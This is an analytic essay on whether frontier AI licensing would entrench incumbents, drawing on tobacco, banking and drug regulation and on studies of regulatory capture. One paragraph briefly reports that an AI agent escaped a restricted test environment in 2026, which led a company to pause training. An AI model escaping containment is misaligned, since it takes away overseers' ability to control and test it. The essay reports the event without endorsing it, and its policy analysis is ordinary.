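AI companies have split over regulation, but the market leader has not consistently favored stricter rules. In tobacco, the company with half the market supported the law for years, while its two largest competitors opposed it. In 2024 OpenAI, which had the best-known AI product, opposed SB 1047, while the smaller Anthropic gave it cautious support. Anthropic began asking for regulation well before it became one of the largest companies in the industry. By May 2026 investors valued it at $900 billion, more than OpenAI.

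Business models explain the split at least as well as size does. Meta is far richer than Anthropic, but it publishes its models' weights, which makes it harder to follow a rule that developers must control how people use their models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that a license might delay. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to models that they keep on their own computers, so they can add safeguards or withdraw a model later.

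This is consistent with the theory of raising rivals' costs, which predicts support from the firm best placed to comply. Amodei's proposals also fit this prediction. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would add less to its costs than to those of a company without them. But a company that sincerely believed in such evaluators would also use them before asking for a law. Amodei says Anthropic's strategy since its founding has been to set an example for competitors.

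OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". It argues that careful companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. Such rules would deliberately impose on rivals a burden that OpenAI had already accepted. Whether that is protectionism or good policy depends on whether the precaution is worth taking.

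### What the systematic studies measured

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. They first listed 27 ways companies can influence regulation, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research and disregarding existing law. Two researchers then read each article separately, marked the methods they found, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

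They recorded 249 instances of influence. The most common categories were attempts to shape knowledge and public debate, and ways of avoiding the law. They also found arguments used to justify the influence in 49 of the articles. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

The articles came from two sources:

- The researchers drew 25 at random from 100 that their own group had collected while discussing corporate influence, so these were almost certain to contain examples.
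- The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI policy, published around major AI summits and negotiations between October 2023 and March 2025. The researchers found no influence in 11 of them.

The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second. The researchers also often disagreed on first reading. They marked exactly the same methods in 21 articles, at least one of the same methods in another 44, and none of the same methods in 35. They later reached agreement, but another team might have agreed on different labels.

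The count does not show how often capture occurs, which Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure. Their list includes exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining of unfair rules, and a company can do either without changing any law. It has no separate category for a company that asks for strict rules to burden its competitors. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that arguments against regulation are common in news coverage, but it can't show that they are more common than requests for protection from competition. The articles also predate the companies' turn toward regulation in 2026.

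The interviews by Wei and colleagues also covered how industry might influence regulation. The experts mentioned these channels most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that officials work on some problems and neglect others | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information that regulators need | 9 |
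| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Interviews can uncover informal influence that doesn't appear in lobbying filings, but they depend on the interviewees' beliefs. The experts' fear of weak rules also predates the height of the fight over SB 1047. Like the news study, this one supports the fear of lax rules more than the fear of a cartel, without measuring either.

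### Equal suspicion

Critics who see company support for regulation as a bid for protection have a plausible account of how that protection would arise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the companies they regulate. Officials who recognize this gap ask for advice, and the dominant companies are best able to give it. A company can benefit from this even if it never asks for a license.

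But companies can use the same advantages to keep rules weak, and technology companies seem to have done this more often. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, even though the paper opposes a central AI regulator and warns that one could be captured. It predicts that much of the pressure on such a regulator would come from other groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and healthcare providers.

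A company's financial interest is therefore a reason to examine its position, whether it supports or opposes licensing. OpenAI supports licensing, which might keep out its competitors. Meta opposes it and might have its models restricted, while Andreessen Horowitz would benefit if its start-ups avoided compliance costs. These interests do not make any of their arguments wrong.

One objection is that lobbying for licensing does different damage from lobbying against rules. A licensing system can keep out companies that nobody will ever hear of, and its beneficiaries will defend it once it exists, while legislators can always add a missing rule later. This is a fair argument for caution about licensing in particular, but it is weaker if a dangerous model could cause harm that no later law could undo, as supporters of licensing fear. The disagreement then depends on the size of the risk, and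 a company's motives are little evidence of that.

Motives are also harder to establish in AI than in tobacco. McDaniel and Malone had thousands of relevant Philip Morris documents, including board presentations and polling. Outsiders have very little comparable material from AI companies. In a May 2015 email that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that the AI project he was proposing would "aggressively support all regulation". He wrote this before OpenAI existed, when he had no market share to protect, but he was also trying to win over Musk, who was already calling for AI regulation.

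## Which features of the three cases frontier AI licensing shares

No US law yet requires a company to get permission before releasing a frontier AI model. Such licensing exists only in bills and papers, while the tobacco, banking and drug laws have produced years of results. Comparing them can therefore show which of the old mechanisms might operate again, but not how strong they would be.

### What US law requires now

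So far, California and New York require large developers to disclose information (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), and Illinois requires both disclosure and audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The three federal bills go further. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, all of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

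| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Control over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | No approval needed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No approval needed |
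| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No approval needed |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Federal bill | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions of models, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | The government could block a dangerous model |
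| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Evaluations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |

The White House has resisted licensing. The Hoover Institution reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for sharing models with federal evaluators and stated that the order should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft.

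A model that needs a license stays off the market until the regulator acts, whereas one that the government can only block stays on sale until then. US drug law has used both approaches. Under the 1938 law, a new drug was approved automatically after sixty days if the regulator did nothing, but the 1962 amendments ended automatic approval. The long waits in the drug and tobacco cases are therefore a warning mainly about the MONITOR Act. The state laws are closer to Dodd-Frank, which added duties for firms already in business.

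### Should AI have an FDA?

The most detailed plan for an AI license is *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. It would work in stages:

- A developer planning a training run above a large computing threshold would need authorization before starting, and would have to agree to security measures.
- During training, the developer and the regulator would write a list of requirements for that particular model and plan a test for each one.
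- After training, the developer would run the tests and the regulator would check the results.
- If the model passed, a certificate would set the conditions for its release and for monitoring it afterward.

*Certified Safe* argues that this approach suits AI because companies develop frontier models in similar stages, only a few models are large enough to need review, and a regulator would learn things that developers now keep to themselves.

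Daniel Carpenter, whose research on drug approval appears earlier, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They see an advantage in approval, which makes companies test more because the regulator usually demands more evidence than they would want for themselves. But they think a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly. Nobody can put reliable odds on the worst harms from AI. The product is also hard to define and several companies may contribute to it, whereas a drug is usually a single compound that one company makes for a stated use.

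Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compare licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They find problems with all four, and expect licensing to harm competition and openness more than disclosure or registration would.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company instead of the model. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. They think AI is more like banking, because a developer keeps changing its models and has to guard them against theft and attack. If they are right, Dodd-Frank is a better guide than the drug amendments to how AI rules would work, although it is a poor example of incumbents asking for regulation. They take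 no position on how strict the rules should be, so a company-based system could still include a license.

The features of the three cases carry over to AI to different degrees:

| Feature | Clearest precedent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs that weigh more on smaller firms | Banking | In part, mainly for mid-sized developers |
| Exemptions below a threshold | Banking | Yes, but the threshold may be hard to maintain |
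| Grandfathering of old products | Tobacco | Only weakly for old models, perhaps more for updates |
| Costly delay | Vaping | Yes, if developers need approval |
| Discretion that favors familiar companies | Drugs | Probably |
| Dependence on industry expertise | Drugs and banking | Yes, and more strongly |
| Competition from unlicensed sellers | Vaping | In part |
| Harm that a regulator can measure | Drugs | Poorly |

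### What a $10 million bill would mean

The table compares a licensing rule that starts at New York's revenue threshold with one that applies to every developer. It assumes that a license costs a developer $10 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork. That figure is hypothetical because nobody has yet had to comply with such a system.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost with a $500 million threshold | Cost if everyone needs approval |
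|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Nothing | 50% of revenue |
| $100 million | Nothing | 10% |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $68 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The largest figure is Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which *Fortune* reported as $17 billion, multiplied by four.

Among companies that have to pay, the smaller one pays a share of its revenue about 136 times as large as Anthropic's. Anthropic would probably pay more than $10 million, because it has more models and more customers to monitor. If costs rose with size as they did in the St. Louis Fed's bank survey, it would pay about $290 million, or 0.4 percent of its revenue, which is still only about a fifth of the smaller company's share.

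The threshold puts companies that have grown large enough to challenge the leaders at a disadvantage, as Trebbi and colleagues' finding about mid-sized firms would suggest. Critics usually describe the burden as falling on start-ups, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue pays nothing. A developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million owes $10 million after adding only $2 million in sales.

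A licensing rule that covers every developer is much closer to what critics fear. Vaping already has such a rule, under which a small maker of e-liquids needs the same kind of authorization as Altria.

Even so, the cost of a license may matter less in frontier AI than in vaping. Mixing a new flavor is cheap, so the application can be the main cost of entering the market. *Certified Safe* cites 2024 forecasts that training a single frontier model could cost $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. The hypothetical $10 million license would cost 1 percent of the lower figure. A company that can't raise $10 million could not have trained the model anyway, so at the frontier the price of computing keeps out far more companies than a license would.

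### Who falls under the threshold

This reassuring result depends on the threshold staying at the right level. Many proposals base it on computing power. California's SB 1047 initially set it at 10^26 operations. Legislators later added a minimum training cost of $100 million because computing was getting cheaper and the rule would otherwise have eventually covered much smaller projects.

According to *Certified Safe*, better algorithms have halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A model as capable as the most expensive ones of 2024 could therefore soon use too little computing to need a license. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the capabilities expected at 10^26 operations will fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to about $1 million by 2028.

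A regulator that wanted to keep licensing models of that ability would have to lower the threshold repeatedly. It would then be regulating developers who spend $1 million on training, for whom the $10 million bill would be ten times their training cost. If it raised the threshold to spare them, it would miss models that it had once considered dangerous enough to license. *Certified Safe* calls this a "deep" challenge that could prevent effective approval unless researchers make much more progress.

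Updating the number also takes time. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that US agencies must follow so many procedures to change a rule that they often avoid it. The tobacco law's cut-off date of February 2007 still applies almost twenty years later.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think computing thresholds were already failing in 2024. That September, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models but was probably trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Much of its ability came from extra training after the main run and from the time it spent reasoning before it answered. They also show that operations are hard to count, since a regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data.

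Their example of a trigger is $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. This would exempt start-ups and small technology companies, and for a company just above the threshold, the $10 million cost would be at most 1 percent of its research budget. Unlike a revenue threshold, it would also cover a company that has billions from investors but few customers.

No size threshold can exempt every newcomer and still cover every dangerous model. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company can build an important model before it has much market power. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons. Congress had an easier task with Dodd-Frank, because a bank's assets are a reasonable measure of how much damage its failure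 would do.

### Old models and new versions

Grandfathering protected cigarette companies because their products from 2007 kept selling. It would protect AI companies less, because an exempt model would soon be obsolete. METR, an organization that tests AI models, rates each model by the longest task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The comparison is rough because METR switched to harder tasks in between, but a license exemption for a model from early 2025 would still be worth little now.

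Grandfathering is more likely to return through updates to licensed models. Developers change their models constantly, and Guha and colleagues ask how large a change should require a new license. If every change required one, companies might put off fixing faults. If small changes were exempt, a company with a licensed model could improve it step by step while a newcomer went through the full review. Tobacco law has a similar shortcut for selling a new cigarette that is close enough to an old one.

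The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices. Guha and colleagues count 950 AI-enabled devices that it had approved by August 2024. The agency has begun to agree with manufacturers in advance on certain updates that will not need another review, but this does not extend to using the device on a different group of patients. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because its developer can't list everything that people will do with it.

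### What six months of delay would cost

The tobacco law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application. In a November 2026 report, METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the best models could handle tasks about three times as long by the end of a 180-day review.

| Length of review | Doublings | Growth in task length at the frontier |
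|---|---|---|
| 180 days, the tobacco law's deadline | 1.6 | 3 times |
| 10.1 months, the median for standard drug applications in 2018 | 2.8 | 7 times |
| 361 days, the fastest approval in Altria's complaint | 3.3 | 10 times |

METR measures task length mostly on software tasks, and a model that handles tasks three times as long isn't necessarily worth three times as much to a customer. Testing a model is also much faster than running a clinical trial, so an AI regulator might need less time. But the same delay would hurt an AI developer more than a cigarette company.

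It is less obvious who would suffer most from a delay. If every developer waited 180 days to release each model, customers would get models later, but developers would reach the market in the same order. Each model would also stay competitive for just as long, because its successors would be delayed too.

If some companies waited longer than others for a license, their competitive order would change. In the simplified drug example, an unknown company waited four months longer than an established one, which matters little for a drug that will sell for ten years. In AI, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles 1.1 times in four months, so the newcomer's model would compete with models that could handle tasks about twice as long as models could when the established company's model came out.

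Even if all developers wait equally long for a license, the wait is harder on a newcomer with nothing else to sell. An established developer can earn revenue from its existing models. It can also use the new model internally to build the next one, unless internal use requires a license too. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring one, but describes secret internal use as one of the hardest violations to detect.

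Leading AI developers would also have reason to fear delay. If a developer is six months ahead of a competitor that doesn't need a license, a six-month review removes its lead. Slow licensing therefore protects an AI incumbent less reliably than it protects a cigarette brand, and a leading developer could end up suing its regulator, as Altria's subsidiaries did.

*Certified Safe* also rates the cost and delay of regulation a "deep" challenge, but expects the process to get faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, though Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that the agency saved some of that time by relying on weaker evidence. At METR's pace, even an 11-month review would span three doublings. The first applicants would probably wait longest. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that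 setting up an agency and its standards would take months or years.

### Discretion and the need for industry's help

Carpenter's research on drug regulation showed that a regulator can favor large companies unintentionally because it knows them better. The plan in *Certified Safe* could easily have the same effect, since officials and the developer would negotiate requirements separately for each model. A company that had been through the process several times would know which tests the regulator trusted and which requirements it might drop. *Certified Safe* itself notes that Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX, an airliner later involved in two crashes.

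*Certified Safe* cites Carpenter and Ezell's warning that companies with more products may get faster approval and need less evidence. It still calls the burden on small and new firms a "shallow" (easily solved) challenge, because the regulator could offer subsidies and extra help. That seems too optimistic, because a newcomer whose tests are subsidized would still lack a record with the regulator. In drug approval, paying for more reviewers hardly reduced the overall advantage of large companies.

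The gap may be smaller in AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US companies at the frontier, so a regulator could get to know all of them within a few years. The disadvantage would then fall on the next company to enter. A regulator overseeing so few companies would also depend heavily on each of them, especially if their fees paid its staff.

Dependence on industry expertise is the feature that applies most fully to frontier AI licensing. The FDA relies on companies to run drug trials, but universities and hospitals also employ people who know how to judge the trials. The companies that build frontier models have much of the knowledge about them, along with the models themselves and the computing power needed to study them. About 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with 9 percent of all people with doctorates, according to *Certified Safe*. The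 FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other experts. An AI regulator would have to recruit from the companies it regulates or compete with their salaries.

Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, powerful incumbents could exploit the rules for economic or political advantage, and the captured rules would themselves cause harms and injustices. The shortage of independent experts is good evidence for this view, but it doesn't show whether companies would push for stricter or looser rules. A regulator that has to ask developers which tests are reasonable may end up with tests that are too expensive for newcomers, or with tests that any model can pass.

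*Certified Safe* reasonably replies that a regulator would see test results from every developer, while each company sees only its own. After some years, the regulator might know more than any single applicant about how models fail. The FDA gained knowledge this way, but it was reviewing drugs long before 1962. An AI regulator would have almost no experience when it began overseeing the most powerful companies in the field.

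### Could open-weight models be the next unlicensed vapes?

In vaping, weak enforcement let unlicensed products take customers from the companies that had applied for licenses. Open-weight models could also take customers from AI companies that apply for licenses, because anyone can download and run them. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, which have little reason to apply for a US license.

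Open models would in some ways be harder to stop than vapes. A model crosses the border as a file that anyone can copy, so customs officers can't seize it as they would a container of e-cigarettes. The developer can't take the file back once people have it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers often can't monitor how people use such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards with very little computing power. It concluded in April 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change.

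Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company normally behaves well toward its regulator because it will need approval for its next product. That incentive has no effect on a developer that never applies for approval.

The comparison with vapes is weaker for business customers. Running a large model for many users takes expensive chips, which most companies would rent from a cloud provider. US cloud providers are easy to find and have a lot to lose, unlike small importers of disposable vapes. A government could probably keep unlicensed models out of much of the business market by regulating these providers, but it might not do so. Vape shops are also easy to find, yet the FDA has rarely sought to fine them for selling unauthorized products.

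Regulating cloud providers would do less to stop a criminal with enough chips of their own. Guha and colleagues expect the problem to grow as smaller models, which need less equipment, catch up with larger ones. Licensing could therefore protect licensed companies from competition without keeping dangerous models from the people most likely to misuse them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider restrictions on who may possess a powerful model, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

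Strict enforcement would also hurt American start-ups that build products on free models from abroad. If they had to switch to licensed models, they would become customers of the large developers. Weak enforcement would spare them, but the licensed developers would then pay costs that their foreign competitors avoid. Supporters of licensing who want both safety and competition would find this choice hard to avoid.

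Large training runs inside the United States are easier to police because few data centers can handle them. *Certified Safe* calls illegal training a "shallow" challenge for this reason. Its argument relied partly on a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, that required owners of large computing clusters to report them. The paper expresses more concern about a licensed developer that gets approval for one model and secretly releases another. Volkswagen cheated US emissions tests in a similar way, with software that cut a car's emissions only in the laboratory.

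### How well can anyone measure the harm?

A drug trial compares patients who take a drug with patients who don't, and counts how many in each group recover. The long record of deaths from smoking leaves no doubt that cigarettes are dangerous. E-cigarettes are harder to judge, because the FDA has to predict how many smokers will switch to them and how many teenagers will start vaping. Much of the litigation over vaping licenses concerns the evidence for these predictions.

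Frontier AI is harder still, because the disasters that licensing is meant to prevent have not happened. The FAA can require a company launching a rocket to calculate the expected casualties from falling debris, but no comparable calculation exists for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon. *Certified Safe* says that a regulator would struggle to write a complete list of requirements, and that a developer would struggle to prove it had met them.

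General-purpose models also have no standard use to test. Guha and colleagues give the example of car crash tests, which imitate common accidents. A regulator can't easily do the same for a model used to write software in one office and advise patients in another.

They also doubt that AI models are always the right target. They compared ChatGPT's answers about creating a pandemic with what they could find on Wikipedia, found similar pointers in both, and suggested that controlling laboratories and materials might do more good. Their comparison used a chatbot from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the danger of the models of 2026. Even so, a license reduces harm only if the model adds to what people could do without it.

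Poor measurement would make several of the other problems worse, because vague standards give officials more discretion and make them more dependent on developers to explain the results. The choice of what to measure can also create bad incentives. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous behavior in a model triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for it.

It would also be difficult to tell later whether a license had done more good than harm. Economists could at least count the new drugs that appeared after 1962, and the FDA could identify old ones that did not work. If no AI disaster followed a licensing law, supporters would credit the license and critics would say the danger had never been real.

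Supporters can reply that waiting for better evidence can also do harm. In 1902 and 1962, Congress acted after medical disasters. It first required safety tests for drugs in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. Advocates of AI licensing want the government to act before a first disaster, so they have to make their case without the kind of evidence that persuaded Congress.
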